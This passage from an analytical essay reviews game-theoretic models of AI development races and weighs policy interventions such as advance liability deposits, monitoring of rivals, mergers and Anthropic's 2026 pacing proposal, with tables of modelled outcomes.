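This rule needs a smaller deposit than Tan's equation suggests. The equation assumes that a firm loses its deposit only if its AGI is unsafe, which happens 20% of the time in the example. If an uncertified firm is sure to lose its deposit, a deposit of 40 deters it as much as a 20% chance of losing 200. The required deposit still grows with the size of the disaster, reaching 400 if the harm to each player is 1,000. Tan accepts that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin and thinks liability would work best for severe disasters that people could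 survive. Even then, a firm might give up the deposit if the prize were large enough.

Requiring a regulator's approval before release can stop firms from skipping tests only if the regulator can recognize an unsafe product and learns of any late changes. It may not learn of them in time, as happened with the 737 MAX. Regulators can also rush when they face their own deadlines. A rule that applies only to launches would not cover an AI company that gained its advantage by using a model internally.

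Tan doubts that a smaller accident could substitute for regulation by frightening competitors into caution, though some people expect it to. Such an accident only changes how bad players think a disaster would be, and that severity cancels out. If each player thinks it is more careful than its rival, the accident could even speed up the race.

NASA and OpenAI both became more careful after accidents, which counts against this prediction. But NASA answered to Congress and OpenAI had customers to keep, and the model leaves out both of these reasons for caution. Neither was about to take a single step that would end the race. Tan acknowledges that a severe enough accident could help by persuading governments to impose liability or prize-sharing.

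### Letting rivals see each other stop

Firms that are willing to stop if their rivals stop need to find out when a rival has done so. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how quickly they must find out. A firm that stops first makes no progress while its rival, unaware, keeps improving and prolongs the danger. If the rival could remain unaware for too long, stopping first isn't worthwhile.

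Suppose that a firm's profits grow by 20% a year with its own progress and fall by 10% a year with its rival's, that the interest rate is 15%, and that a disaster has a hazard rate of 24% a year while either firm continues. Stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that will otherwise keep racing only if the news arrives at a rate above

0.15 × 0.2 / (0.24 − 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.21 a year,

which means an average delay of less than 4.7 years. With slower news, both firms may race until disaster strikes, although they could also manage to stop together. If the hazard rate were 30%, they could tolerate a delay of 6.7 years, because ending the danger would be worth more.

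Faster news can make things worse when firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its rival is irrational and will never stop. With the same numbers, two firms that are in fact rational would behave as follows:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| 8 years | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
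| 4 years | Both race until disaster |
| 1 year | At most a 17% chance that both race until disaster |

If a firm needs eight years to learn whether its rival has stopped, the two firms can agree to stop on the same day, because a firm that carried on to check would face years of danger before it found out. With a delay of four years, checking involves little enough danger that each firm prefers to check before stopping, so neither stops. With a delay of one year, a firm is willing to stop before its rival does, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

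A monitoring scheme that is only moderately fast may destroy an agreement that would have survived under a slower one. In this example, this happens when the average delay is between about 2.4 and 5.3 years. If each firm thought its rival was less than 30% likely to be rational, both would race no matter how fast the monitoring was.

### Revealing hidden progress

Firms may also keep improving a product in secret after they have agreed to slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that agree to advance only as fast as safety research does. Each firm deploys its new models after a fixed lag and keeps them secret until then. A firm that cheats can therefore build a lead before its rival sees anything, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

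For the earlier example of pacing, with an interest rate of 15%, their equations give the longest lag at which the firms can keep to the agreed pace:

| Hazard rate above the safety limit | Longest lag |
| --- | --- |
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 2.1 years |
| 8% a year | 8.2 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any |

Secrecy is most harmful when the danger is barely large enough to make slowing down worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag before outsiders learn of their internal work by letting evaluators, such as the research group METR, follow it.

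The model probably understates the need for outside evaluators. It assumes that an AI model does no harm until the firm deploys it, but OpenAI had no plans to release the main AI model in the Hugging Face breach. The evaluators would also have to be accurate. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, both firms race forever once one sees its rival depart from the agreed pace, so a false alarm could start the race that the evaluators were meant to prevent.

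### Revealing who is ahead

Monitoring a rival's progress might reduce risk-taking for most of a race but provoke it near the finish. If the leader in Tan's model were sure that its rival could not deploy for a long time, it would stop worrying about preemption. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, it would wait until AGI was worth 35, its own break-even point, instead of deploying at 10. Near the finish, however, knowing the rival's progress could provoke the unsafe release in self-defence that Tan fears. Tan proposes combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so that a follower has less to lose by holding back.

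Governments that require disclosure should therefore consider what kind of information firms must reveal. There is a good case for making drug companies publish failed trials. Companies save money by learning from each other's failures, as Krieger found, and a rival's failure gives them no reason to think they are about to be beaten.

Disclosing progress is a riskier intervention because it can lead firms to file for patents too soon, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, or spur on a rival that is level in the race, as in Kocourek's.

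A safety warning contains both kinds of information. In Ding's model, warnings still reduced expected risk, but the laboratory warned only when doing so protected it from an accident. A rule that forced laboratories to publish every warning would remove that choice. Laboratories could instead give the details only to a regulator and to the people who need to defend themselves, which would reveal less to the rival.

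### Reducing the number of competitors

Merging some of the firms should make the race slower and safer if, as Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found, more competitors mean more speed and less safety. In the model behind the windfall clause, cutting the number of firms from five to two also reduces the risk of disaster, from 45% to 23% (see the table above).

Which firms merge also matters. In that model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the next firm. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 40%. If two followers merged and their combined strength cut the lead to 0.1, the risk would rise to 80%, even with one fewer competitor. A merger between the two strongest firms is more likely to help, but competition authorities have the most reason to oppose it.

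Judd and colleagues describe how joint research could harm society. If Ford, General Motors, Honda and Toyota did all their engine research together, they might slow it down to protect sales of their existing engines. Firms that cooperate on research may also find it easier to fix prices.

The effect of government research money on safety also depends on the number of firms. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, extra resources have opposite effects on safety above and below a critical number of firms, so a subsidy that would improve safety after a merger could reduce it beforehand.

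### Agreeing on a pace

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report 1,386 signatories. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the leaders of several rival companies supported him. He had said in January that he would like companies to slow down together, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

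*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law requiring companies that develop the most advanced models to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

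The wait gives people time to study a model before it speeds up further research. How much it slows the race depends on how long each generation of models takes. If a generation takes six months, a 90-day wait stretches it to about nine, so companies advance at two thirds of full speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, safety research moves at half of full speed, so the technology would still get further ahead of it, but a third as fast as without the wait. To stay within the safety limit, companies would have to wait as long as they spent building the model. They could undo some of the delay by preparing the next training run while they waited.

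A company not covered by the law would gain on those that are. If it needed six months per generation while the leader needed nine, it would erase a two-generation lead in three years. The race would then be close, which is when firms in many of the models cut the most corners. This is a strong reason to make the effort international, as requested in the open letter.

Companies could sometimes slow down without a law. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, both racing and pacing are possible when the hazard rate above the safety limit is between 5% and 10% a year. Companies could hold each other to the slower pace by threatening to race forever if anyone broke the agreement, provided they would notice a breach in time. A government could help by bringing them together and checking their progress. Below 5%, both companies would rather race, so only an enforceable rule would slow them down. Such a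 rule might still be worthwhile, because companies in the model count only their own lost profits and ignore the harm to everyone else.

For an intervention to work, slowing down or stopping also has to reduce the danger. In most of *Racing to Ruin*, the risk of disaster ends once both firms stop, but Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that remains dangerous afterwards. Each firm then compares the growth in its profits only with the extra danger from going further, since it can't escape the danger that already exists. The two firms that stopped in year 10 in the earlier example would never stop if the danger were permanent and the interest rate were 15%. A higher level of permanent danger makes stopping even less attractive, because firms have less of a future to protect.

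David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping rules for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have also warned that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established companies.

The critics could be right even if Amodei's plan makes AI safer. A rule that keeps newcomers out reduces the number of competitors, which makes the race less dangerous in the theoretical models but also lets the remaining companies charge more. The wait deserves this criticism less than other parts of the plan, because it would apply to whichever company had just built a much stronger model, usually an established one. Risk assessments and outside tests deserve it more, because they may cost a small company almost as much as a large one and so would weigh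 more heavily on newcomers. Limiting these requirements to the most capable models would reduce the problem.

None of these measures reduces every kind of risk, and some reduce one while increasing another:

| Intervention | Kind of risk it mainly acts on |
| --- | --- |
| Second prize | Corner-cutting, which it reduces; variance choice, where a small prize can prolong gambling |
| Prize-sharing or a windfall clause | Corner-cutting that could cause a shared disaster |
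| Earlier or later finish line | Effort, and corner-cutting if the line moves past the safety tests |
| Liability paid in advance | Corner-cutting |
| Approval before release | Corner-cutting |
| Monitoring of rivals | Effort, and corner-cutting by a follower that sees it is about to lose |
| Publishing failures | Effort wasted on projects that are unlikely to work |
| Fewer competitors | Effort and corner-cutting |
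| Agreed pace | Effort |
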